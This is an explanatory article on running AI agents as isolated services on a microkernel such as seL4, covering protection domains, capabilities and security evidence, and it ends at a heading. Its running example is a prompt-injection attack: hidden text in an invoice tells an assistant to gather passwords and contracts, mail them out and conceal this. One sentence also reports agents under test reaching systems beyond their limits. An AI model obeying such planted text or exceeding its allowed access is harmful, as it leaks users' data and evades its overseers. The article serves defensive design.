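# Isolating AI services on a microkernel: protection domains, capabilities and kernel-mediated communication

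## AI agents, kernels and the problem of excess authority

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out on a computer, such as opening files, running programs, fetching web pages and sending mail. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and decides which programs may use it. A microkernel is a kernel that handles only isolation, scheduling and communication, and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. Isolating AI services on a microkernel means splitting an agent into several programs and having the kernel keep their memory separate, limit what each can access, and carry every message between them. The techniques come from operating-systems research that began in the 1960s. Their use for AI agents dates mostly from 2025 and 2026 and is largely limited to designs and prototypes.

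Isolating AI services on a microkernel addresses the problem of excess authority. A program's authority is everything the system allows it to do, and an agent usually has far more authority than its task needs.

### The tool-use loop

A language model by itself changes nothing in the world. It is a function from a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) to a probability distribution over the next token, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, describe it, and it has no side effects and no lasting state. It becomes an agent when a programmer wraps a loop around it:

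1. A program gathers text: the user's request, some standing instructions, a description of the available tools, and a record of the task so far.
2. The model receives this text and returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as "read file" and a file name.
3. Other code checks the call. At the least it checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form.
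4. The tool runs. Only at this step does anything happen to a file, a mailbox or a remote server.
5. The program adds the tool's output to the record and goes back to the start, until the model returns a final answer or the loop reaches a limit.

The loop has four roles. The planning service keeps the state of the task and decides, with the model's help, what to attempt next (steps 1 and 5). The inference service holds the model's weights and turns input text into output text or proposed tool calls (step 2). The tool orchestrator checks the proposed calls and has the permitted ones carried out (step 3). A tool worker does one kind of job, such as reading files or sending mail (step 4). Real products divide the work in roughly this way but use other names. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) lists a planner, model endpoints and tool adapters among the parts of a modern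 agent. The parts don't have to be separate programs. The model often runs on a vendor's servers, while the rest commonly runs in one program on the user's machine.

In step 5, the contents of a file or web page enter the same stream of text as the user's request, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the material it is meant to work on. Prompt injection is text in that material that exploits this weakness to make the model follow an outsider's instructions.

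Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI assistant to read the invoices in one folder, total them, and email the total to the accountant. One invoice comes from a fraudster, who has added instructions for AI assistants in pale grey type below the line items. The instructions are to collect the contracts and saved passwords on the computer, send them to a different address, and finish the job without mentioning any of this. A well-trained model may ignore these instructions, and perhaps usually will, but the harder question is what happens when it complies.

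### Authority that comes with the user account

A processor runs code in at least two modes. Code in kernel mode can use all of the machine's memory and devices. Applications run in user mode and have to make requests to the kernel through system calls. A system call is a controlled jump into kernel code, which checks the request and then performs or refuses it.

On Linux and Windows, the check depends mainly on who is asking. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020), an introduction to a microkernel that Heiser's group developed, explains the Linux version. Each file has a few bits that record what its owner, the members of its group and everyone else may do with it. Each running program carries a user identity, which the kernel checks against those bits. A tax package and a program downloaded a minute ago therefore have the same rights if they run under the same identity. This is called ambient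 authority. A program has it because of who started it, and does not have to present a permission for the specific thing it wants to access.

Heiser's example of what this scheme handles badly closely resembles the invoice task. A user wants an untrusted program to process one file without being able to access her others, and Linux has no clean way to arrange this. Containers and similar mechanisms are workarounds, which Heiser prefers to call hacks.

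So if the whole assistant runs as one process with the bookkeeper's permissions, the gap between the task and the authority looks like this:

| | The task needs | The process can also |
|---|---|---|
| Files | to read one folder of invoices | read, change or delete almost anything the bookkeeper can |
| Mail | to send one message to one address | write to anyone, in her name, with attachments |
| Network | whatever the mail service requires | contact any server the machine can reach |
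| Programs | to add up some numbers | start a shell, install software, schedule a job for tonight |
| Saved notes | nothing | plant instructions that the assistant will read in later sessions |

The hostile paragraph needs only the first two rows. The model proposes tool calls to list the home directory and then read the password file, and the kernel allows both because the identities match. The mail then goes out through the tool that the task legitimately requires. No one has broken into the computer. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an injected instruction inside a tool's output is well-formed data and violates no system-call policy. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design mostly by engineers at Tencent, attributes the problem to a mismatch between the task that users authorise and the general powers that the operating system grants,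 such as opening files and connecting to servers, which are each harmless alone but very potent in combination.

Several remedies would take less work than a new kernel. For example, the developer could add a standing instruction telling the assistant to ignore commands found in documents, but that rule is more text in the same stream as the documents. Li and colleagues compare such rules with three classical requirements for an access check: no request can bypass it, nobody can tamper with it, and someone can verify that it works. They conclude that prompt rules meet none of the three.

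Checks in the agent's own code do better, since code gives the same result every time, but they work less well for tools that can do many things. *ContractWarden* (2026), a proposal for kernel-enforced limits on agents, points out that one accepted tool call may lead to a shell, an interpreter, further programs and direct system calls. A check on the original call covers little of what follows. The checking code also tends to run inside the program it checks. Zou and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose policy engine shares a process with the agents it governs, so an attacker who gains control of that process also controls the engine.

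An operating-system sandbox is stronger still and well worth having, but it applies the same limits to the whole agent. If the sandbox allows access to the invoice folder and outgoing mail, every part of the agent can read invoices and send mail, including the part that parses files from strangers. Li and colleagues searched current agents for counterparts to 116 protection and management mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks. They judged 11 to be properly present and 65 to be missing.

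An agent's authority can last too long as well as be too broad. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes coding agents that need a file for one step but keep access to it for the rest of the run. In the invoice task, the assistant no longer needs the folder once it has the total, but it can still read the folder while it writes the email.

### Monolithic kernels and microkernels

When a kernel isolates the parts of an agent from one another, an attacker who cannot bypass the kernel will try to compromise it. The attack's chance of success depends a good deal on how much code runs in kernel mode.

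Linux is a monolithic kernel: its file systems, network protocols and device drivers all run in kernel mode, alongside the code that enforces isolation. When a program reads a file, the request passes through several of these layers without leaving kernel mode, and a bug in any of them can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Windows also keeps most such services in its kernel. On a microkernel, the program instead sends the request as a message to a file server, which sends another message to the disk driver. Both the file server and the driver are ordinary user-mode programs. The kernel carries the messages and checks that each sender has the right to send them. An attacker who takes over the driver can still do harm, but only through what the driver can reach.

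The usual measure of this exposure is the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware and software whose failure could break a given security guarantee. The TCB differs from one guarantee to another. On a microkernel, the TCB for the guarantee that the invoice parser cannot send mail consists of the processor, the kernel and whatever program handed out the initial permissions, so it excludes the language model. The TCB for the guarantee that the emailed total is correct includes the model if the model does the adding, whatever the kernel. On Linux, both TCBs also include every driver loaded into the kernel.

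Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the size of mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines of code. He infers that they contain thousands of faults, using a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and making some allowance for better programming since that rule appeared. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines, few enough for its developers to have proved mathematically that the code matches its specification. Nobody has done this for anything the size of Linux.

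In his earlier introduction, Heiser reports a study of known critical Linux compromises, which found that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and reduced another 55% to below critical severity. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the study comes from the group that built seL4 and estimates outcomes for hypothetical systems, but it is hard to dispute that the design would help. A small kernel does not guarantee security, though, and Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in three commercial microkernel-based systems, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx.

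A microkernel's drawback is that it provides very few services. seL4 has no file system, networking or device drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". He writes that most successful deployments so far involved seL4's creators or companies that hired several graduates of his university. Agents make this problem worse because they depend on a huge amount of existing software, most of it written for Linux. A common compromise is to run Linux in a virtual machine on top of the microkernel. The microkernel then protects the rest of the system from that Linux, but doesn't protect programs that share the same Linux from each other.

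### Two things called an "AI operating system"

Sharma and Shah complain that people use the phrase "AI operating system" for model platforms, agent runtimes, orchestration products and schedulers. This section distinguishes two of its meanings, because the systems they describe share a vocabulary but provide very different protection.

In the first, the "operating system" is a runtime, a program that manages agents on top of an ordinary kernel. The best-known example is *AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which was built to let many agents share one language model. Its "kernel" has a scheduler, managers for memory, storage and tools, and a set of "system calls". In one test on a coding benchmark, with many agents competing for a single model, scheduling cut the total running time from 152 minutes to 74.

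The AIOS kernel is a weak security boundary. It is itself an application, and it reaches the hardware through the system calls of the ordinary operating system underneath. Each AIOS "system call" is a thread in a Python program, and threads in one program share memory. Access control relies on a table that maps each agent to a privilege group, which the access manager checks before one agent reads another's data. This works well against an agent that makes its requests through the access manager, but an attacker who could run code inside the AIOS process could edit the table, and the processor would not prevent it.

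In the second meaning, the kernel that runs in the processor's privileged mode separates the AI services. AgenticOS is one such design. Its lowest layer, the "Ghost Kernel", only isolates memory, schedules processor time, and records cryptographic fingerprints of what it started so that others can verify them. Agents run above it in capsules that have no general system calls. Zhao and colleagues describe an architecture rather than an installable system, and they leave the engineering of the capsules open.

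Some projects fall in between. AgentKernel, despite its name, complements an ordinary kernel. It adds checks on identity, incoming text, memory and tool use, and relies on hooks in the kernel below to enforce its decisions about tools. One can classify most of these systems by what stops a hostile component from accessing another component's memory. In AIOS, that protection, where it exists, comes from the ordinary operating system.

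### The threat model

A threat model specifies which parts of a system might misbehave, how badly, and which parts the design relies on. For an agent divided into services on a microkernel, it assumes that any component except the kernel and a few named others may be wrong, manipulated by prompt injection, or fully controlled by an attacker.

The invoice task shows how these cases differ. The model may misread a figure and send the accountant a bad total, with no attacker involved. It may follow the grey paragraph, in which case the software works as written but the proposed tool calls serve the fraudster. Or the invoice file may be malformed in a way that exploits a bug in the parsing library and runs the fraudster's code inside the file-reading worker. Improving the model's judgement would not stop this last attack, because it doesn't involve the model. Misbehaviour without an outside attacker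 has also occurred in practice. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had reached systems outside their intended limits.

Recent proposals all distrust the model, but to different degrees. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), from work at the Open Compute Project, an industry group, assumes that models may be incorrect or adversarially influenced, and calls for a deterministic boundary between their reasoning and its effects. Santos-Grueiro treats everything the planner produces as a request to judge, including its stated reasons for needing access, but excludes attackers who take over the runtime or bypass the checks. Zhao and colleagues include an attacker who can run any code inside the agent's capsule. This assumption justifies a kernel, because checks inside a program offer little protection once an attacker is running code in it.

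The processor and its memory protection must still behave as documented, the kernel must be correct, and the program that distributes authority at the start must do so correctly. Zhao and colleagues add to this list the cryptography and the policy, meaning the human approvals and the statement of what the task may do. Each rule also depends on the component that enforces it. If mail may go only to the accountant, for example, some program compares the address on each outgoing message with the permitted one. That program is trusted for that rule, even if it is small and little else depends on it.

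## Protection domains: what separates one service from another

Suppose the malformed invoice has let the fraudster run code inside the file-reading worker, while another part of the assistant holds the password for the mail account. Whether the fraudster's code can read that password depends on where the boundary between the two parts runs and what enforces it. On a microkernel, the boundary surrounds a protection domain, a unit of software that has its own memory and capabilities and that the kernel isolates from other units. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and grants the right to perform certain operations on it.

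### The parts of a protection domain

seL4 itself has no object called a protection domain. It provides smaller objects, and developers have to put a domain together from them. The seL4 Microkit, a framework for building systems on the kernel, does this for them from a short description. In Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 Microkit*, the research group behind seL4 lists the ingredients as an address space, access rights, a thread, a right to processor time and an object for wake-up signals. For isolation, the parts that matter are these:

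- The address space is the set of memory addresses that the domain's code can use, each with permission to read, write or execute.
- The capability space is a table, in the kernel's own memory, of all the capabilities the domain possesses. It limits what the domain can get the kernel to do.
- A thread is a sequence of instructions that the processor runs. A domain can in principle have several, but a Microkit domain has one.
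- The processor-time budget limits how long the domain can run.
- The fault handler is the program that the kernel notifies when a thread attempts something illegal.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *Microkit User Manual (v2.3.0)*, a domain that has used up its budget can't run again until its next period begins, so its share of a processor core never exceeds budget ÷ period. A budget of 1,000 microseconds in a period of 10,000 limits the invoice parser to 10% of a core, even if a bad file sends it into an endless loop. To get this cap, the designer has to set a period longer than the budget. The two are equal by default, which lets a looping domain starve every lower-priority domain on the same core.

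Isolating two services requires separating both their memory and their capabilities. In seL4, each thread has links to an address space and a capability space, and threads can share either one, according to slides on the kernel from the Barkhausen Institut, a German research institute. If two threads share memory but only one has the capability to send mail, an attacker who controls the other can overwrite the first thread's data and make it send whatever the attacker likes. Two ordinary Linux processes under one user account have roughly the opposite problem, because their memory is separate but they share the same authority.

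A new Microkit domain starts with only its own program in its address space, as Trustworthy Systems explains in its tutorial. Anything more has to appear in the system's description. On Linux, by contrast, the developer has to take authority away.

### How the processor keeps memory separate

The addresses in a program are virtual, which means that the processor translates each one before it reaches a memory chip. The component that translates them is the memory-management unit (MMU). When the worker's code reads from an address, this happens:

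1. The MMU splits the address into a page number and a position within the page. A page is a fixed-size block of memory, often 4 KiB.
2. It looks up the page number in the current page table. Each entry gives the location of a physical block of memory, called a frame, and the permitted kinds of access.
3. If there is an entry and it permits the read, the MMU goes to that frame and the read succeeds. The kernel takes no part.
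4. If there is no entry, or the entry forbids the read, the processor abandons the instruction, switches to kernel mode and jumps to a fixed place in the kernel's code. This event is a page fault.

Each address space has its own page table. When the kernel switches from the worker to the planning service, it changes a processor register so that the MMU uses the planning service's table. The same address therefore leads to different frames in the two domains. More importantly, no entry in the worker's table leads to the planning service's private memory, so the fraudster's code cannot reach that memory through any address.

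The attacker can't edit the table, because it also sits in memory that the worker can't address. In its *Frequently Asked Questions on seL4*, the seL4 Foundation explains that frames are the only kernel-managed objects that user programs can access directly, while only the kernel can access objects such as thread records. The worker can't switch to a different table either, because the instruction that changes the register works only in kernel mode and faults in user mode. The attacker's remaining option is a system call, a request that the kernel add the planning service's frame to the worker's table. The kernel refuses unless the worker has a capability to that frame.

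The MMU checks memory accesses by the processor. Devices such as network cards and AI accelerators can often access memory without going through it, so they need separate controls.

After a fault, the kernel suspends the thread and sends the thread's fault handler a message describing what happened. The Microkit's default handler is a domain called the monitor. In a debugging build it prints the details. Otherwise it does nothing, and the faulty domain stays stopped. A designer can instead make the worker a child of a supervising domain, which then receives the message and can let the worker continue, leave it stopped or restart it. The Microkit's restart call only sets the point from which the program runs, so the supervisor also has to restore the worker's data, or the fraudster's changes may survive.

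### Three awkward cases

Developers use the word "isolated" loosely, so it is worth trying the definition on cases where the answer is less obvious.

If an assistant loads an invoice plug-in and a mail plug-in into one process, they share an address space and so form a single protection domain. Even if each plug-in has a file listing its permissions, hostile code in the invoice plug-in can read the mail password directly from memory, because the lists only restrict code that complies with them.

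An inference server that handles the bookkeeper's conversation and a colleague's at the same time is also one domain to the kernel. The server's own code tracks which text belongs to whom, and a bug in that code could show one user's invoices to the other without any illegal memory access. If each user had a separate server, the kernel would enforce the boundary, but copying a large model's weights for every user would take a lot of memory. The weights don't change while the model runs, so in ordinary memory the servers could all map one read-only copy and keep their conversations in private pages. This doesn't directly apply to an accelerator, whose memory has its own controls.

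A planning service and a tool worker that use the same library for reading dates are still two domains if each has its own address space and capability space. They can share the library's code by mapping the same frames with permission to read and execute but not to write, so neither can alter what the other runs, though they might still learn something from each other's timing. If the library also keeps a table of settings that both can change, a compromised worker can feed the planner false ones. It is easy to share writable data by accident in the Microkit, because a mapping allows reading and writing unless the designer specifies otherwise. Even with separate domains, a bug in the library is exploitable in both if hostile text reaches both.

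### Processes, containers, virtual machines and language sandboxes

The same questions help with other kinds of isolation: what do two neighbours share, and what has to work for them to stay apart?

| | What separates neighbours | What they share | What has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microkit protection domain | Page tables and capability spaces | The microkernel, and any memory the designer maps into both | The processor, the microkernel and the code that set up the system |
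| Unix process | Page tables and user identities | A monolithic kernel, the file system and often one user's authority | The processor and the whole kernel |
| Container | The same, plus a restricted view of files, processes and the network | A monolithic kernel | The processor, the whole kernel and the container's configuration |
| Virtual machine | A further layer of address translation and simulated devices | A hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, and the physical devices | The processor, the hypervisor and any device software that serves both |
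| Language sandbox | Checks by a compiler or language runtime | One address space and one process's authority | The compiler or runtime, plus whatever protects the process |

A Unix process and a protection domain use the same page-table hardware, which protects memory equally well in both. They differ in how much kernel code can undo that protection and how much authority they come with. A container reduces a process's authority but not the amount of kernel code that can undo its memory protection.

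A virtual machine can be a strong boundary because the guest has its own kernel and the interface to the hypervisor is comparatively narrow. seL4 can act as the hypervisor, with a user-mode program called a virtual machine monitor simulating the devices. Heiser explains that each virtual machine has its own monitor, so a guest that takes over its monitor does not gain access to anything that belongs to another guest. The Microkit enforces this separation by allowing each protection domain to manage only one virtual machine. Tools that need Linux but must be isolated from each other can therefore each run in a separate virtual machine, though this takes memory for several copies of Linux.

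Language sandboxes are among the isolation methods with the least overhead. A browser's JavaScript engine, for example, can run code from many sources in one process, and a call from one piece to another may take little more time than an ordinary function call. Such a sandbox would be enough for a snippet of model-written code that adds up invoice totals. But a bug in the engine can expose everything in the process, so it makes sense to put the sandbox inside a protection domain that holds nothing valuable.

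### What Windows, Linux and macOS offer agents

Developers who stay on a mainstream system have better options in 2026 than a plain process. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) let developers state what an agent may do and have Windows enforce it. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue*, the early preview can run AI-generated code in a separate process with restricted access to files and the network, and GitHub's command-line coding assistant already uses this. It can also give an agent its own login session, with a separate identity and no access to the user's desktop, clipboard or input devices. Microsoft plans to add small virtual machines for riskier work, but until then the isolation depends on the Windows kernel.

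Nono, an open-source sandbox from a company called nolabs, uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, which are existing kernel features that let a process permanently give up privileges. Help Net Security's *Nono* describes a newer feature that gives each tool call its own file access, network access and credentials, which expire when the call ends. The tool receives a stand-in instead of the real password or key, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real credential into requests to the approved service.

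That last idea suits the invoice task well. The mail tool could send its message without holding the password, and the file-reading tool could run with access to one folder and no network. Fraudulent code in the file reader then could not send the contracts anywhere. But the kernel enforces only part of this. The proxy, an ordinary program, decides which requests get the real credential, so it belongs to the trusted computing base for the password.

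A process under Landlock comes quite close to a protection domain, with private memory and narrow authority. But Landlock works by removing access, so the kinds it doesn't cover remain available unless something else blocks them. Help Net Security relies mainly on the makers' accounts of both products and reports no independent test of either. Even so, most developers would get more protection per hour of work from a tool like Nono than from moving to a microkernel. Whether moving is worthwhile depends on how often attackers can get through the large kernel underneath.

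### Evidence from critical Linux vulnerabilities

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, examined all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical as of late 2017, meaning a score of at least 9 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. For each one, they asked what would have happened on a hypothetical operating system with all of Linux's functions, built from separate services on seL4. The hypothetical victim was a bug-free application that needed a network connection, stored files and a display. They assumed the worst plausible outcome of each attack, so if arbitrary code execution was described as possible, they assumed the attacker could achieve it.

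Two of the three researchers rated each vulnerability independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three vulnerabilities had descriptions too thin to classify. The other 112 came out as follows:

| Effect on the application | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 29% | A wireless driver bug that lets a crafted packet overwrite kernel memory; in a user-mode driver, it would reach only the driver |
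| None, provided the kernel is formally verified | 12 | 11% | A page-permission bug that gave apps kernel privileges on some Nexus phones |
| It loses the use of a service | 19 | 17% | A compromised network service drops all packets |
| An attacker can read or alter some of its data | 43 | 38% | A file-system bug exposes stored files |
| As bad as on Linux | 5 | 4% | A touchscreen driver can rewrite the phone's firmware |

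40% of the vulnerabilities disappear and all but 4% fall below critical. Heiser's later summary of the study leaves out the 12 that depend on verification. A developer using the Microkit today has reason to doubt that those 12 count, because the Microkit uses a configuration of seL4 whose code-level proof is unfinished.

The direction of the result is convincing, but the exact split is much less certain. Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, which doesn't include errors of judgement. The raters were assessing their own group's design, and the paper doesn't report how often the first two raters disagreed. The study also doesn't count the bugs that the new services in its hypothetical system would have had.

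Biggs and colleagues' most generous assumption is that the application protects itself against the services it uses, for example by encrypting its files. They concede that most existing applications don't. Their treatment of a bug in ext4, a common Linux file system, shows how much this assumption matters. In their discussion, they rate the bug as a threat only to availability, because encryption would protect the application's data. In their full list of results, they rate it as a threat to confidentiality and integrity too.

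Agent designers should worry most about the 38% row. A compromised file service on a microkernel can't take over the machine, but it can still leak the invoices, and perhaps the contracts too, if it stores both. Giving the assistant a file service that can reach only the invoice folder protects the bookkeeper more than moving the file system out of the kernel does.

### Creating domains in advance or on demand

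The Microkit fixes the set of domains before the system starts. A designer writes a system description file that lists every domain, shared memory region and communication channel. A build tool turns the file into a bootable image, and at startup a program called the initialiser creates the objects and distributes the capabilities. The current limit is 63 domains, which the seL4 Foundation calls relatively arbitrary.

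The big security advantage of this static approach is that a reviewer can read the file and see which services can interact. If the file contains no channel or shared memory connecting the invoice parser to the mail service, even indirectly, the parser has no intended way to send mail, and nothing the model proposes later changes that.

Agents fit this awkwardly because the bookkeeper may install a new tool or ask for a job that needs six file readers with different folders. A designer could prepare a pool of spare workers and have a supervisor restart one for each task, but the supervisor would have to clear out the previous task's data and authority every time. Trustworthy Systems is working on loading code into domains late and replacing it while the system runs. It aims for a fixed set of domains whose contents and connections can change.

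Carrels, a research prototype from the same group, provides containers on seL4 that the system can create, destroy and move while it runs, according to Guangtao Zhu's abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). The containers are intended for microservices, small server programs that together make up a larger application. Carrels builds on LionsOS, a modular operating system for seL4 that is itself largely static. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper by LionsOS's developers, reports that LionsOS outperformed Linux on workloads that switch frequently between programs, so splitting a system into many domains need not make it slow.

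Trustworthy Systems wants the project to let each new instance of a service start with different access rights, such as a different identity for a cloud service, which would suit agents particularly well. An assistant could start one file reader for the invoice folder, destroy it once it had the total, and start another for the next job with no trace of the first. Trustworthy Systems also wants containers to start and stop at least as fast as Linux containers. Zhu reports low overhead so far but calls the performance results preliminary, and doesn't mention AI agents in the abstract.

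Creating domains on demand also changes what the system has to trust. In a static system, the initialiser hands out authority only once, before any hostile invoice arrives. A dynamic system needs a program that can create domains and give them capabilities for as long as the system runs. If that program acts on requests from the planning service, the fraudster's text can influence those requests, so the program has to refuse a request for a worker with access to everything.

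## Capabilities and the different things called capability tokens

A program that creates protection domains must also give them authority, which on seL4 it does by giving them capabilities. A capability combines designation (identifying an object) with authority (the right to do something with it). Linux separates the two, using a path to identify a file and the user account to determine the authority to open it. The invoice assistant can therefore name the bookkeeper's password file even though nobody gave it that file. In a capability system, the assistant could not refer to the file in a request without a capability to it.

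The idea goes back to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn's 1966 design for computers that run several people's programs at once. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) counts this design among the pure capability systems. Each computation in the design had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and indicated the permitted actions, such as reading or executing. The program used a capability by giving its position in the list. seL4 works in much the same way.

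### Inside a seL4 capability

Suppose the file-reading worker gets its invoices from a file service that also has other clients. Part of the worker's capability space might look like this:

| Index | Object | Rights | Badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The file service's endpoint | Send | 41 |
| 4 | A frame of memory shared with the file service | Read | None |
| 5 | Empty | | |

An endpoint is the kernel object that domains use to send and receive messages. The table is in the kernel's memory, so the worker's own code contains only the numbers 3 and 4.

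The object field is a pointer that only the kernel follows. It never changes, so a capability always refers to the same object. What the rights allow depends on the type of object. Rights to a frame cover reading and writing, while rights to an endpoint cover sending, receiving and passing on other capabilities in a message. The worker in this example can send requests to the file service but can't receive the requests other clients send there.

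None of these rights is specific to invoices, because seL4 has no concept of a file. The file service can instead use a badge, a number that the kernel attaches to messages sent through a given capability. According to the seL4 API reference, the receiver gets the badge of the capability the sender invoked. The file service could keep its own record that 41 means "the invoice folder, reading only". The kernel guarantees that a message marked 41 came through the capability with that badge, but the file service has to enforce the limits on access. According to the Barkhausen Institut, nobody can change or remove a badge once it is set, so the worker can't pose as client 42.

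Heiser lists ten types of object that seL4 capabilities can refer to, including threads, address spaces, interrupts and the tables that hold capabilities. The right to a share of processor time is also a capability. In his account, every system call invokes a capability, so a domain with an empty capability space can request almost nothing from the kernel.

### One invocation, step by step

When the worker wants the next invoice, the following happens:

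1. The worker prepares its request, puts the index 3 in a processor register and makes a system call.
2. The kernel finds its record of the calling thread, which contains a capability to the root of that thread's capability space. The worker has no say in which table the kernel uses.
3. The kernel looks up index 3. If the slot were empty, the call would fail here.
4. The kernel reads the capability in the slot and checks that it permits sending. If it doesn't, the kernel abandons the operation.
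5. The kernel delivers the request to the file service, together with the badge 41.

A slot may hold a capability to another table, so the index can be more complicated than a row number. In a two-level layout, for example, the 32-bit hexadecimal address 00000103 has four parts. The first four digits, 0000, must match the first table's fixed value. The next two, 01, select slot 1, which holds a capability to the second table. The following 0 must match the second table's fixed value, and the final 3 selects slot 3 in that table. These fixed values, which seL4 calls guards, allow a small table to serve a large range of addresses.

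Programs handle capabilities only through such numbers, even when copying a capability. In rel4team's *seL4 capability 学习记录*, a set of study notes with kernel code in Rust, a program requests a copy by giving the positions of the source and destination slots. The kernel then makes the copy without ever putting the capability's contents in the program's memory.

### What happens when a model prints the token

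Other systems use "capability" for different things, and "capability token" can mean any of them. A useful way to distinguish them is to consider what happens if a language model prints the token in its output and an attacker reads it. This could realistically happen because a model's inputs and outputs are text, and an attacker can use prompt injection to ask for anything in the input.

| Kind of token | What the attacker reads | What the attacker can do with it |
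|---|---|---|
| Entry in a kernel table (seL4) | A slot number | Nothing in the attacker's own domain |
| Tagged hardware pointer (CHERI) | An address and some permissions | Gain no access, though the address may help with another attack |
| Secret or signed string (Amoeba, macaroons) | The token itself | Whatever the string permits, unless the service also requires other proof |
| Object reference in a programming language (E) | A description of the object | Nothing |
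| Permission list (Linux capabilities, AgentBound) | The names of permissions | Choose a better target, but gain no access |

The kernel keeps each domain's capabilities in a table and looks them up by number. If an attacker's code uses the number 3, the kernel checks the attacker's own table and finds either nothing or a capability the attacker already had. Sending the number to another domain doesn't transfer the capability, because the kernel treats the number as ordinary data. To transfer a capability, the sender must hold it and send it through an endpoint capability that permits transfers.

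The number can still cause harm in the domain whose table it refers to. If the planning service invokes whichever slot number the model outputs, the grey paragraph in the invoice can cause the service to use any of its capabilities. It would be safer for the planning service to accept only tool names from a short list and look up the slot itself.

Unix file descriptors are similar to these entries. When a Linux process opens a file, the kernel gives it a file descriptor, a small number that refers to an entry in the kernel's table for that process. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities. One difference is that processes pass file descriptors to each other through Unix sockets, and access to a socket depends on an access-control list, a record of who may use a resource. Opening the file also relies on ambient authority.

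CHERI, a processor extension developed at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, turns pointers into capabilities. Each CHERI pointer includes the limits of the memory it covers and the kinds of access it permits. The hardware also keeps a one-bit tag for each pointer, which ordinary instructions can't set. If a program overwrites part of the pointer with plain data, the processor clears the tag and will no longer use those bits as a pointer. An attacker who copies a pointer's printed bits into memory can't use them as a pointer either, because the copy has no tag. CheriOS, a research operating system for this hardware, uses CHERI pointers to isolate programs that share a single address space.

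CHERI programs can store capabilities in memory next to their data, which raises an objection that W. E. Boebert made in 1984. Suppose one component can read both the contracts and a shared area of memory, while the mail component can read and write the shared area. The designer wants to keep the contracts from the mail component. But the mail component can store its write capability in the shared area, and the first component can then read that capability and use it to copy the contracts there.

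Miller and colleagues accept that this attack works wherever programs can send capabilities over any channel that carries data. They answer it by controlling the transfer of capabilities separately from the transfer of data, as nearly all capability systems do. seL4 does this by keeping capabilities in kernel tables. CHERI has separate permissions for loading and storing capabilities, so a pointer to the shared area can allow plain data but not tagged pointers.

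In Amoeba, a distributed operating system from the 1980s, a capability was a string of bits that included a number too long to guess, and a server accepted any request that came with the right number. An API key, which a program sends to a web service to show that it may use the service, works in the same way. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), a paper about keeping such credentials away from AI agents, cites the warning in the web standard for bearer tokens that anyone who has a token gets the access it grants. Anyone who can read a log, email or model output that contains the token can therefore use it.

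Macaroons (2014) reduce the damage by letting the holder of a string add restrictions to it. The service has a secret key *k* and computes a signature *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier), where HMAC is a function whose output nobody can produce without the key. To add a restriction *c*₁, such as "only to the accountant", the holder computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁) and passes on the identifier, *c*₁ and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The service can recompute the chain of signatures from *k* and check the request against each restriction. A recipient can add more restrictions but can't compute *s*₀ from *s*₁, so it can't remove *c*₁.

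If the model prints this macaroon, the attacker can send mail to the accountant, which is much less harmful than leaking the mail password. A restriction can also require separate proof of who is making the request, so that the printed string alone isn't enough.

In some programming languages, a reference to an object can work as a capability. In a mailing-list post named after the paper *Capability Myths Demolished*, Frantz (2015) says that a program must be able to get a reference only by starting out with it, receiving it or creating the object. The program must also be able to do nothing with the reference except invoke it or pass it on in an invocation. Frantz argues that Java would follow these rules without the parts of its library, such as the File class, that give every program access by name. A program in the E language receives what it needs when it starts, so one that receives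 no file access can't open files.

A printed reference is only a description, and these languages provide no way to turn a description back into a reference. But this protection depends on the language runtime, as it does for the language sandboxes described earlier.

Linux "capabilities" are permission flags that divide up the administrator's powers. The CAP_CHOWN flag, for example, lets a process change the owner of any file. The process doesn't have to present a token to use this power, so the authority is ambient, and the flag can't limit it to one file. An attacker who takes over the process gains power over every file, though seeing the flag's name printed wouldn't help them.

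*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in a similar way for tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Many of these servers run with all the permissions of the user who started them. AgentBound attaches a manifest to each server that lists which of 18 general permissions it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. The user then approves specific folders and addresses, and AgentBound starts the server in a container with access to only those. The paper describes a malicious server that is presented as a Google Maps place search but sends its requests to a different address, which the container's firewall would block.

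A manifest entry such as "read files" is not a capability in seL4's sense. It doesn't refer to a particular object, the server never presents it, and all the code in the container gets the same access. It is still a useful description from which a system could create real capabilities.

Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests for 296 popular servers and asked the developers of 96 of them to check the results. According to those who replied, 80.9% of the manifests were correct as written, and the 18 permissions covered everything the servers needed. In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the threats and added 0.6 milliseconds on average. However, the container installs the server's package before it restricts the network, so code that runs during installation has unrestricted network access. Bühler and colleagues also acknowledge that access control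 can't stop an attack that stays within the approved permissions.

### The dispute over access-control lists

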